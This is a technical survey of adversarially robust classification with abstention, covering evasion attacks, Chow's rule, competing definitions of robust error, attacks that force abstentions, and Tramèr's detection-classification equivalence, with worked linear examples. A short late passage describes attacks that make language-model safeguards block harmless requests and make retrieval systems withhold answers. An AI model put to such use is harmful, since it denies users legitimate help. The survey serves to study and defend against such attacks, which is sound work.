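# Adversarially robust classification with abstention, and pseudo-calibration

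## Evasion attacks, abstention and the losses that measure them

Adversarially robust classification with abstention is a branch of machine learning theory. It deals with classifiers that face an attacker and may abstain, which means giving no label and incurring a small fixed penalty. The attacker alters an input slightly to try to cause a wrong label. Researchers study how much harm the attacker can still do, what they can prove about it, and which training losses lead to good classifiers. The work on training losses includes pseudo-calibration, a variant of calibration. Calibration is a condition used to check whether reducing a training loss also brings the classifier closer to its real goal. Pseudo-calibration entered the literature through an incorrect definition in a 2020 paper.

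### Evasion attacks

A classifier with two possible labels, +1 and −1, assigns each input x a real-valued score α = f(x). The sign of the score gives the label, and its absolute value gives the confidence. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) defines evasion attacks as manipulations of input data that evade a trained classifier at test time. The attacker can change only the input, not the trained classifier.

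*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces evasion attacks to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker can compute good attacks by following the gradient of the classifier's score. One of the two papers, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, posted online in 2017), gives the formulation that later theory mostly keeps. The attacker starts from a malicious sample, such as a PDF file carrying malware, and looks for the point with the lowest score within a maximum distance of it. Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as the distance limit allows because an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary, though enough to fool the classifier,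 could be undone by a small change to the threshold. Abstaining near the boundary has much the same effect as that change, since it catches the samples that only just cross.

The distance limit, γ, is called the attack budget. The attacker may replace x with any point x′ satisfying ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ, which is a ball of radius γ around x. Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, though other measures are common, such as the largest change to any coordinate. Which distance is sensible depends on the application. A spammer can alter only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning, and someone hiding malware in a PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

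The ball is an idealisation that gives a precise condition to prove things about. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the inputs it marks as uncertain to human analysts, which is a form of abstention. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of gradient computations. Apruzzese, one of those researchers, describes the uncertain inputs as close to the decision boundary. The abstention mechanism therefore matches practice fairly well, but the small-ball attacker matches it less well, because a cropped image can be far from the original in Euclidean distance.

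To measure performance without an attacker, one normally uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the later corrected version of *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, work with its worst case over the ball, the robust 0-1 loss:

ℓ_γ(y, x, f) = 1 if some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ has y·f(x′) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

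The product y·f(x′) is positive when the sign of the score matches the label y, and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. An input that the classifier labels correctly can therefore still have a loss of 1, if the classifier mislabels another point in the ball around it. The average loss is the share of inputs on which an attacker with budget γ can get a wrong label, including those the classifier would have got wrong anyway. This doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Because the loss is a maximum over the ball, no attacker who stays inside the ball can exceed it, though one who has to guess at the model may do worse.

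### Abstention and Chow's rule

Some inputs are hard to classify even without an attacker. When the posterior η, the probability that the label is +1 given the input, is near 1/2, any predicted label is wrong about half the time. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, give the example of tumour diagnosis, where a mistake is serious and it makes sense to hand doubtful cases to an expert. The literature usually calls abstention "rejection" or a "reject option". Their loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and d for abstaining. In medicine, d would depend on the price of further tests and the harm of delay.

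The best decision at a given input then follows from comparing three expected costs:

- Answering +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η, so it costs 1 − η.
- Answering −1 is wrong with probability η, so it costs η.
- Abstaining costs d whatever the label turns out to be.

Answering +1 has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − η < d, or equivalently η > 1 − d. Answering −1 has a lower expected loss than abstaining when η < d. When η is between d and 1 − d, the expected loss of abstaining is no higher than that of either answer. This is Chow's rule (*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still takes it as the optimal notion of rejection.

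When d = 0.2, the rule answers +1 if η is above 0.8, answers −1 if η is below 0.2, and abstains otherwise. At an input with η = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4 for answering +1, 0.6 for answering −1 and 0.2 for abstaining, so the classifier should abstain. If it could not abstain, its best answer would be +1, with twice the expected loss.

The penalty d for abstaining has to lie between 0 and 1/2. The better of the two labels is wrong with probability equal to the smaller of η and 1 − η, which never exceeds 1/2, so if d were higher, choosing that label would always beat abstaining. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) point out in *ATRO* that at d = 0 a classifier can abstain on every input without penalty. Bartlett and Wegkamp also interpret d as the largest chance of error one is willing to tolerate on any single answer. With d = 0.2, a classifier that follows Chow's rule never answers when it has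 more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

The rule asks for less information than it seems to. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost of 0.2 to make the point: once one knows that η is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A classifier has to sort inputs into three groups and need not estimate η itself. That is why a single score can do the job. Pick a number ρ, answer with the sign of α when |α| > ρ, and abstain when |α| ≤ ρ. The scores from −ρ to ρ form the abstention band. (Some methods, *ATRO* among them, train a separate function to decide when to abstain. This is more flexible, and harder to analyse.)

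In terms of the product yα, the abstention loss is a staircase with two steps:

ℓ(yα) = 1 if yα < −ρ, d if −ρ ≤ yα ≤ ρ, and 0 if yα > ρ.

A given score is not guaranteed to put the right inputs in the band. Chow's rule is defined in terms of η and the band in terms of α, so training has to make the two agree.

### A linear classifier under attack

A small example, used from here on, makes the effect of an attack easy to calculate. It follows the setting of *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024). Inputs are vectors of length at most 1, and the classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x, with a weight vector w of length 1. The half-width of the band is ρ = 0.3, the attack budget is γ = 0.1 and the loss for abstaining is d = 0.2. In two dimensions, taking w = (1, 0) makes the score equal to the first coordinate of the input.

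Suppose the attacker adds a vector Δ of length at most γ. The new score is w·x + w·Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·Δ| is at most the length of w times the length of Δ, which is at most γ because w has length 1. So no attack can move the score by more than γ = 0.1. The attacker can reach this limit by moving along w. When the true label is +1, Δ = −γw lowers the score by exactly γ, and when it is −1, Δ = +γw raises the score by γ. In both cases, the worst attack turns yα into yα − γ.

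The search over a ball of points therefore reduces to a subtraction. For a linear classifier with unit-norm weights and no abstention, the robust 0-1 loss is 1 when yα ≤ γ and 0 otherwise, which is the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted right by γ. Bao and colleagues also prove that the altered input is valid, meaning that its length is at most 1, which the argument above does not show. If the true label is +1 and the score is between 0 and γ, the attacker can subtract (w·x)w from x, which moves the input onto the decision boundary without increasing its length.

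Shah and colleagues prove the same for the abstention loss. They write the staircase as a sum of two steps, one of height 1 − d at −ρ and one of height d at ρ, and take the worst case of each step separately. In general this can overstate the damage, since the two worst cases might need different attacks. For a linear classifier one move is worst for both steps, and the sum equals the true worst case. Both steps shift right by γ. With the numbers of the example:

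| yα | Loss without attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| from −0.3 to just under −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| from −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| above 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The attack raises the loss in two cases. The classifier correctly labels an input with label +1 and score 0.35, but if the attacker lowers the score to 0.25, it abstains and the loss is 0.2. An input with label +1 and score −0.25 is already in the abstention band, and if the attacker lowers its score to −0.35, the classifier gives the wrong label and the loss rises from 0.2 to 1. Assigning a loss of d to every abstention, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input, is a choice, and other authors count errors differently.

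The clean shift depends on the classifier being linear and on the Euclidean ball. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to γ, the score of a linear classifier moves by up to γ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is still easy to compute. For neural networks, Kato and colleagues cite a proof that finding adversarial examples is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Practitioners instead use heuristic searches such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and moves the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. A heuristic can miss the worst point, so a robust loss measured this way is a lower bound on the true one.

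### Surrogate losses and conditional risk

All the losses so far are step functions, which are awkward to train on because they are flat almost everywhere. A small change to the weights usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction for the update. Minimising even the plain 0-1 loss is also NP-hard, as Bao and colleagues note. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) similarly note that the abstention loss is non-convex, so minimising it directly on data easily becomes infeasible.

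The usual solution is to keep the step function as the target loss, the one that should end up small, and to train on a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − yα}, which falls linearly until yα reaches 1 and is zero beyond that. The hinge loss is convex in α, so every local minimum is a global one, and the same is true in the weights of a linear score if they are unconstrained. For abstention, Bartlett and Wegkamp make the loss steeper when yα is negative. Their loss equals the hinge loss for yα ≥ 0 and 1 − a·yα for yα < 0, where a = (1 − d)/d. With d = 0.2, a is 4, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

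To see whether a surrogate pulls in the right direction, it helps to look at one input at a time. Fix an input with posterior η, and suppose the classifier gives it score α. The label is +1 with probability η, and the loss is then ℓ(α). It is −1 with probability 1 − η, and the loss is then ℓ(−α). The expected loss at that input is the conditional risk:

C(α, η) = η·ℓ(α) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−α).

The total risk of a classifier is the average of this quantity over all inputs. For the abstention loss without an attacker, the formula reduces to the three expected losses used in Chow's rule: 1 − η for scores above the band, d inside it and η below it.

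Under attack, the analysis is less simple because the attacker's best move depends on the label. Take η = 0.6 and α = 0.25 in the running example. If the label is +1, the most harm an attack within the budget can do is keep the score in the abstention band, where the loss is 0.2. If the label is −1, the attacker raises the score to 0.35, the classifier wrongly answers +1, and the loss is 1. The conditional risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. This is higher than the risk of 0.4 for answering +1 with a score safely above the band, or 0.2 for abstaining with a score near zero.

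The same formula applies to surrogate losses. For Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss with d = 0.2 and η = 0.6, the conditional risk is 1 + α for scores between 0 and 1, and 1 − 2α for scores between −1 and 0. It rises in both directions from α = 0, so training moves the score to the middle of the band and the classifier abstains, as Chow's rule does at this η. At η = 0.9, the conditional risk falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.5 at α = 1 and then rises, so training moves the score to 1 and the classifier answers +1, again matching Chow's rule. With no attacker, a convex surrogate can therefore lead the classifier to the right decision at each input, and calibration is the general form of this check.

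The calculation at η = 0.9 assumed that the score could take any value, but a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 cannot give a score larger than the length of the input. The smallest conditional surrogate risk that any classifier in the example can reach therefore depends on the input's length as well as on η. At η = 0.9, this risk is 0.75 for an input of length 0.5, where the best available score is 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 for an input of length 1.

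## What counts as an error when a classifier may abstain

In the running example, an abstention incurs a loss of 0.2 whether or not an attacker caused it. Many papers on abstention under attack count abstentions differently, and the choice can determine whether a defence looks fairly good or almost useless. Let h(x) be the classifier's output, which is ⊥ (abstain) when the score f(x) is in the abstention band and the sign of f(x) otherwise. The original, or clean, input is x, and x′ is any point in the ball around it, including x itself.

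### Free abstention on altered inputs

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the robust error with detection. For an input x with label y, the loss is:

1 if h(x) ≠ y, or if some x′ has h(x′) = −y, and 0 otherwise.

Abstaining on a clean input counts as a full error, since ⊥ is never the right label, but abstaining on an altered input does not count as an error. Tramèr counts clean abstentions as errors to rule out a classifier that abstains on everything, which would otherwise have no errors. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, still use this definition. They also adapt it to classifiers that adjust to the batch of test inputs before answering. For these classifiers, an abstention is an error only if the attacker has not altered the input.

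Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, make the case for free abstention. A diagnostic model that suspects an attack can ask for further tests. A self-driving car that cannot identify an object can avoid it, come to a controlled stop or ask a human to take over. Any of these is much better than a wrong answer. Laidlaw and Feizi keep two kinds of error apart and minimise a weighted sum of them:

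P[h(x) ≠ y] + λ·P[some x′ has h(x′) = −y].

They call P[h(x) ≠ y] the natural error and the other probability the adversarial error. A low λ suits applications that need an answer to nearly every clean input, and a high λ suits those where a wrong answer does great harm and an abstention does little. λ can usefully go only so high, because a classifier that always abstains has a natural error of 1 and an adversarial error of 0, so its total is 1 for any λ. A classifier with a natural error of 0.1 and an adversarial error of 0.2 has a higher total once λ exceeds 4.5.

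Laidlaw and Feizi also work out the trade-off for a classifier that abstains within a distance ρ of its decision boundary. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose signed distance from the boundary is at most t, where the distance is negative for inputs on the wrong side. The natural error is then F(ρ), and the adversarial error is at most F(γ − ρ). In the running example, the weight vector has length 1, so the signed distance is yα. The natural error is the share of inputs with yα ≤ 0.3, and the adversarial error is the share with yα < −0.2. A wider band raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error.

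Measured by the robust error with detection, a band of half-width 0.3 is far too wide for this example. Every input with yα below −0.2 is already an error, since the classifier fails to label it correctly even when it is clean. Narrowing the band therefore removes errors and adds none until its half-width ρ reaches γ/2 = 0.05. At that width the errors are the inputs with yα up to 0.05, compared with 0.1 if there were no band. Tramèr proves a general result with the same halving of the budget, that detecting attacks at distance γ is equivalent to classifying correctly at distance γ/2 if computing time is unlimited.

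### A fixed cost for every abstention

Kato and colleagues and Shah and colleagues instead keep the cost d from Chow's rule and let the attacker maximise the loss. The loss at an input is the largest value, over all x′ in the ball, of:

1 if h(x′) = −y, d if h(x′) = ⊥, and 0 if h(x′) = y.

*ATRO* feeds the altered input to both the classifier and the separate function that decides when to abstain, so the attacker can target either. Kato and colleagues also mention a weaker attacker who can fool only the classifier.

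Shah and colleagues find this maximum awkward to analyse, which is why they take the worst case of each step of the loss separately. For a band on a single score, this gives the same loss as one joint worst case, even if f is not linear. Both steps, of height 1 − d at −ρ and of height d at ρ, fall as y·f(x′) rises, so the point with the lowest y·f(x′) is the worst point for both. There are three cases to check:

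- Some x′ in the ball has y·f(x′) < −ρ. Both steps apply at that point, so the loss is 1 by either method.
- No x′ goes that low, but some x′ has y·f(x′) ≤ ρ. Only the step of height d applies, and the loss is d by either method.
- Every x′ has y·f(x′) > ρ. Neither step applies and the loss is 0.

This depends on how we split the loss. Suppose we had split it into 1 for a wrong label plus d for an abstention, with d = 0.2. If an input has label +1 and score −0.25, the attacker can push it out of the band to a wrong label. Taking the worst case of each term separately would then give 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is more than the loss any single attack can cause.

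*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) does something similar. It studies systems that send each input either to a model or to one of several experts, and it uses a separate worst case for each destination. With one model and one expert, its formula adds the two losses whenever the attacker can send the input either way, although the input can only go to one of them. The surrogate loss that Kato and colleagues derive is loose in a similar way. One of its terms grows as the abstention function rises and the other grows as it falls, so the worst point for one term may not be the worst for the other.

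### A cost that depends on the size of the change

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to free abstention. Like Laidlaw and Feizi, they use self-driving cars as an example, but they draw the opposite lesson. If the car abstains on a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, it may not know how to react, and a human has to step in. They argue that a classifier ought to get small changes right, whereas abstaining may be the best it can do on large ones. In what they call stratified rejection, the cost of abstaining is therefore a function c(r) of the distance r between x′ and x, and it never rises as r grows. The loss is the largest value, over all x′ in the ball, of:

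1 if h(x′) = −y, c(‖x′ − x‖) if h(x′) = ⊥, and 0 if h(x′) = y.

The cost function is either a step or a ramp. The step cost is 1 for changes up to some fraction s of the budget γ and 0 for larger changes. The ramp cost for a change of size r is (1 − r/γ)^t, which falls from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the edge of the ball, and t sets how quickly it falls.

The formula also covers two of the earlier definitions. It gives the fixed cost when c(r) = d at every distance, and the robust error with detection when c(0) = 1 and c(r) = 0 for every r above 0. Chen and colleagues mistakenly list *ATRO* among the works that make abstention on altered inputs free, although *ATRO*'s loss includes a cost for every abstention.

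The right cost function varies between applications, and the people training a classifier may not know it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve. For each fraction s between 0 and 1, let R(s) be the share of inputs for which an attacker can get either a wrong label within distance γ or an abstention within distance sγ. R(0) is the robust error with detection, and R(1) counts every abstention as an error. For a smooth cost function that falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = γ, the total loss is a weighted average of the curve:

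total loss = −∫₀¹ R(s) dc(sγ).

For the ramp with t = 1, this is the plain average of R(s), and a larger t gives more weight to small values of s. For the step cost, the total loss is R(s) at the chosen s. The fixed cost does not start at 1, so calculating the total loss requires both the curve and the number of clean inputs on which the classifier abstains and the attacker cannot get a wrong label.

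### The same inputs under each definition

The table scores five inputs from the running example, all with label +1. The fixed cost is d = 0.2, and the ramp has t = 1.

| Clean score | What the attacker can do | Robust error with detection | Fixed cost | Ramp cost | Natural error + λ × adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Force an abstention | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
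| 0.1 | Nothing; the classifier abstains anyway | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.25 | Turn an abstention into a wrong label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| −0.5 | Nothing; the label is wrong anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |

The definitions disagree mainly about the inputs with scores 0.35 and 0.1. At 0.35, the attacker has to lower the score by 0.05 to reach the band, which takes half the budget, so the ramp cost is 0.5. With a fixed cost, both inputs are equally bad. Under the robust error with detection, the input at 0.35 is not an error, and the one at 0.1 is as bad as a wrong label.

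The loss assigned to abstaining on a clean input also determines whether Chow's rule still applies. At η = 0.6 and a fixed cost of 0.2, the rule is to abstain. Under the robust error with detection, a safe answer of +1 has an expected loss of 0.4 and abstaining has a loss of 1, so the classifier should answer. The same holds for the ramp cost. Under these definitions, abstention helps only against attacks, not on inputs that are hard to begin with. A theory that builds on Chow's rule therefore needs the fixed cost.

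The fixed cost also seems closer to the operator's actual burden. When a human has to take over from a car, the trouble does not depend on how much someone altered the sign, and nobody at the scene knows that distance. The stratified cost is better understood as a way of grading classifiers. It penalises them for abstaining on inputs they could reasonably have got right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that costs could depend on the input as well as on the distance.

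### What free abstention hides

A classifier that labels every clean input correctly and abstains on any altered input has zero robust error with detection. With a fixed cost d for abstaining, an attacker can make it lose d on every input. Under the ramp cost, the attacker can bring the loss as close to 1 as they like, because even a tiny change makes the classifier abstain.

Chen and colleagues found a real defence that behaves much like this. They tested CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training), which abstains when the classifier's confidence is low, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4. CCAT did well by the usual measures, abstaining on only 1.82% of clean test images and reaching 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. But for 99.30% of the test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, a twentieth of the attacker's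 limit, could make it abstain.

CCAT's loss in this test was 0.245 when abstaining on altered images never counted as an error, and 0.994 when abstaining on images changed by up to 0.02 did count. Several competing defences had a loss of 1.000 under both rules, so CCAT's large lead over them under the first rule came almost entirely from abstentions that the second rule counts as errors.

Some defences with good scores still do well when certain abstentions count as errors. In the same experiments, a classifier with ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) that abstained at low confidence had a loss of 0.084 on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Counting abstentions as errors on changes of up to a twentieth of the budget raised this only to 0.085, while CCAT's loss rose from 0.168 to 0.926. The choice of definition therefore affects some defences much more than others, and the robust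 error with detection doesn't show which. Neither does the abstention rate on clean inputs, since Chen and colleagues set each defence's threshold so that it abstained on about 1% of the clean digits it would have got right.

### Forced abstention as an attack

An attacker may want the classifier to abstain rather than give a wrong label. This is an attack on availability, and it is the easier goal when the classifier has an abstention band. In the running example, an input with label +1 and score α above 0.3 needs a change of α − 0.3 to reach the band, but a change of more than α + 0.3 to get a wrong label. At α = 0.35, these thresholds are 0.05 and 0.65. Widening the band makes wrong labels harder to cause and abstentions easier to cause by the same amount.

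Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured such an attack. Their system checks the decisions of an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance, and hands doubtful cases to a human. It predicts how long a machine will last rather than sorting inputs into classes, but its way of abstaining raises the same problem. It handed over 8% of decisions on normal data, and 96% when an attacker made small changes to the sensor readings, chosen to trigger the check. The agent made no wrong decisions, because almost all of them went to a human. Arunkumar et al. put the cost at $43 of human labour per decision, with no maintenance value in return. They offer no defence, but they call the attack "loud" because a sudden rise in abstentions alerts the operator. They suggest using the abstention rate as an alarm, though they have not tested this.

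Fixing the abstention rate in advance does not solve the problem. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives to setting a cost d. One fixes the coverage, meaning the share of inputs that get an answer, and minimises the errors among them. The other fixes a tolerable error rate and maximises the coverage. *Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise measures performance by answer quality and coverage together. But coverage on clean data is a poor guide to coverage under attack. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated their check to abstain on at most 5% of clean data on average, and that guarantee does not apply to data that an attacker has altered.

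When humans or other models handle the difficult cases, an attacker can also choose which of them receives an input. Montreuil and colleagues describe attacks that send inputs to less suitable experts or overload them. In one scenario, the attacker steers queries to a colluding expert who earns a fee for each one. In an image classification test, attacks on the routing cut an existing system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. The experiments show that an attacker can misdirect inputs, but they don't show how much harm overloading would do, because they measure accuracy and not the experts' workload.

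Language models are open to similar attacks, although these attacks change text and don't fit the small-ball model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attackers who insert text into prompt templates so that a model's safeguards block harmless requests. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. The attack makes these systems withhold an answer even when the documents contain good evidence for it.

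The robust error with detection does not count forced abstentions. If a classifier labels every clean input correctly, an attacker can make it abstain on all of them and its error is still zero. The adversarial error of Laidlaw and Feizi does not count them either. If each abstention has a fixed loss d, the attack raises the average loss from 0 to at most d, which is 0.2 in the running example. Even this is probably too low for a large attack. All of these definitions score each input separately and take the average, so the thousandth abstention of the day counts the same as the first, but a team that can review fifty cases a day will leave the other 950 waiting.

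## How abstention changes what an attacker can achieve

An abstention band makes it harder for an attacker to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The attacker has to bring yα from above ρ to below −ρ, a drop of more than the band's full width, 2ρ. In the running example, the score changes no faster than the input moves, so the input has to move by more than 2ρ = 0.6. Without the band, the same input is only guaranteed to keep its correct label for moves of up to ρ = 0.3, because the label can become wrong as soon as the score reaches zero.

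For other classifiers, the distance depends on how quickly the score changes as the input moves. If moving an input by a distance t never changes its score by more than L·t, the attacker has to move it by more than 2ρ/L. A neural network can have a very large L, so a small change to the input may be enough to cross a wide band of scores.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, therefore measure the band in the input space. They call a classifier globally robust if no two inputs within γ of each other get different labels, although either may get an abstention. A classifier that always answers can only meet this definition by giving every input the same label, but one that abstains on everything within γ/2 of its decision boundary is globally robust. The straight line between any two inputs that it labels differently crosses the boundary, and each input is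 more than γ/2 from the crossing point, so the two are more than γ apart.

Global robustness requires neighbouring inputs to get consistent labels, but those labels may still be wrong. The abstention band does not help if the classifier confidently mislabels a clean input. In the running example, the band is six times as wide as the attack budget, so the attacker cannot turn any right answer into a wrong one and can add wrong answers only where the classifier was already abstaining.

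### The price of the band

Suppose that yα is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. This drops the earlier limit on input length, since scores can now exceed 1. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Without a band, an attacker with budget 0.1 gets a wrong answer whenever yα ≤ 0.1, which happens for Φ(−1.8), or about 3.6%, of inputs. With the band, the attacker needs yα < −0.2, and the share falls to Φ(−2.4), or about 0.8%.

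The classifier pays for this in abstentions. On clean inputs it abstains when yα is between −0.3 and 0.3:

Φ(−1.4) − Φ(−2.6) ≈ 8.1% − 0.5% = 7.6%.

Under attack it abstains when the clean value of yα is between −0.2 and 0.4:

Φ(−1.2) − Φ(−2.4) ≈ 11.5% − 0.8% = 10.7%.

This attacker causes a wrong answer where it can and an abstention otherwise. The share of right answers under attack drops from 96.4% to 88.5%, so the classifier loses nearly three right answers for every wrong one it avoids. At this width, the band lowers the average loss under attack as long as d is below about 0.26.

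| Half-width ρ | Wrong answers under attack | Abstentions on clean inputs | Abstentions under attack | Average loss under attack (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no band) | 3.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 7.6% | 10.7% | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 0.044 |

Widening the abstention band always reduces wrong answers, but with d = 0.2 the average loss is lowest at a half-width of about 0.19. At a half-width of 0.5, the average loss is higher than with no band.

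### Detecting at γ and classifying at γ/2

The factor of two in the geometry also appears in Tramèr's equivalence between detection and classification, so it is not specific to linear classifiers. Tramèr proves the equivalence with two constructions. Let h be a classifier that may abstain, which Tramèr calls a detector, and let g be a classifier that always answers.

If a detector h has a robust error with detection of β at budget γ, we can use it to build a classifier g whose robust error at budget γ/2 is at most β. On input x̂, g outputs h's label if h gives one. If h abstains, g searches the ball of radius γ/2 around x̂ for a point on which h does not abstain, and outputs h's label for that point. If there is no such point, g outputs a random label.

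If the detector h makes no error on a clean input x with label y, then h(x) = y, and h either outputs y or abstains everywhere within γ of x. The attacker moves x to some x̂ at most γ/2 away.

- If h answers at x̂, its answer is y, and g copies it.
- If h abstains at x̂, the search is bound to succeed, because x itself lies within γ/2 of x̂ and h answers there.
- The search may find a different point z, but z is within γ/2 of x̂ and so, by the triangle inequality, within γ of x. The label of z is therefore y as well.

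So g is right under attack on every input that h handles without error, and its robust error cannot exceed β.

The other construction turns a classifier g with robust error β at budget γ/2 into a detector h whose robust error with detection is at most β at budget γ. On an input x̂, h checks whether g gives the same label throughout the ball of radius γ/2 around x̂. If so, h outputs that label. Otherwise, it abstains.

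Let x be a clean input with label y, and suppose g outputs y everywhere within γ/2 of x. Then h(x) = y. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ at most γ away, the midpoint between them is within γ/2 of both, so g outputs y there. The ball of radius γ/2 around x̂ therefore contains at least one point that g labels y. Either g outputs y throughout that ball and h(x̂) = y, or the label varies and h abstains, and neither outcome is an error.

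For the normal distribution in the worked example, a linear classifier with an abstention band of half-width 0.05 has a robust error with detection of Φ(−1.9), about 2.9%, at budget 0.1. Without the band, the same classifier has a robust error of also about 2.9% at budget 0.05.

Tramèr compares the search for an accepted point to decoding an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits by checking whether the message is valid, but recovering the original by choosing the nearer valid message works only if at most one bit was flipped.

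A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector. But a detector built from a classifier may be less accurate on them than the classifier, because it abstains on clean inputs close to the boundary.

Tramèr states both directions for an arbitrary metric, but the proof of the second needs a midpoint between the original and altered inputs, which doesn't exist under some metrics. Suppose distance is the number of changed pixels and an attacker may change one, so γ = 1. No image is at distance 1/2 from both the original and the altered version. A ball of radius 1/2 contains only the image at its centre, so the constructed detector never abstains, and a one-pixel attack that fools g also fools the detector. For Euclidean distance, or for limits on the largest change to any coordinate, the midpoint exists and the proof holds.

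Limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors. If no classifier for some task can have a robust error below β at budget γ, no detector can have a robust error with detection below β at budget 2γ. (Tramèr gives the detector's budget as γ/2, which doesn't follow from the theorem.) Results on how much training data is needed for robustness also carry over, but proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not, because the constructed classifier is itself hard to compute.

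What if some abstentions on altered inputs do count as errors? Chen and colleagues answer this for two labels with a more general version of the second construction. Their classifier abstains within δγ of the boundary of g, for some δ between 0 and 1, and abstentions on changes of up to sγ count as errors. Its error is then at most the robust error of g at the budget

max{(s + δ)γ, (1 − δ)γ}.

The term (s + δ)γ is how close to the boundary an input has to be for a small change to bring it into the band. The term (1 − δ)γ is how close it has to be for an attacker to move it at least δγ past the boundary. The best choice is δ = (1 − s)/2, which makes the two terms equal and gives a budget of (1 + s)γ/2. With s = 0 this is Tramèr's γ/2. The advantage shrinks steadily as s rises and disappears at s = 1, when every abstention is an error. Chen and colleagues also show that for some data distributions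 no classifier can beat their bound.

### What the theorem implied for published detectors

Both constructions leave training unchanged and do all the extra computation when handling each test input. For a neural network, that computation is infeasible in general. Finding an accepted point in a ball is a non-convex search, and a failed search does not prove that no such point exists. Checking that a label is constant throughout a ball requires ruling out every attack within that ball.

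Tramèr therefore offers the theorem as a test of plausibility. If a detector really has 75% robust accuracy at some budget, then someone with unlimited computing time could turn it into a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget. One can then look up how well the best known classifiers do at half the budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on ImageNet (a much larger collection). For 12 of the 14, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. (An earlier workshop version by Tramèr has a count of 10 out of 13.)

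The detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 is a typical case. They claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, whereas the best classifier reached 30% at a budget of 1.45. Another detector was claimed to reach at least 74% on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often simply replace one digit with another. The claimed results for three of the 12 detectors beat the best classifiers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, too small a gain to call a breakthrough, though Tramèr's way of converting the published figures tends to understate the claims.

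The claims were inflated mainly because most of the papers did not try adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, including its abstention rule. They showed that a detector caught certain fixed attacks and concluded that it would catch all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors completely. Two detectors passed the test, with claims of 66% where the best classifier had 79% and 30% where it had 55%. Passing shows only that their claims are not surprising, not that the detectors work.

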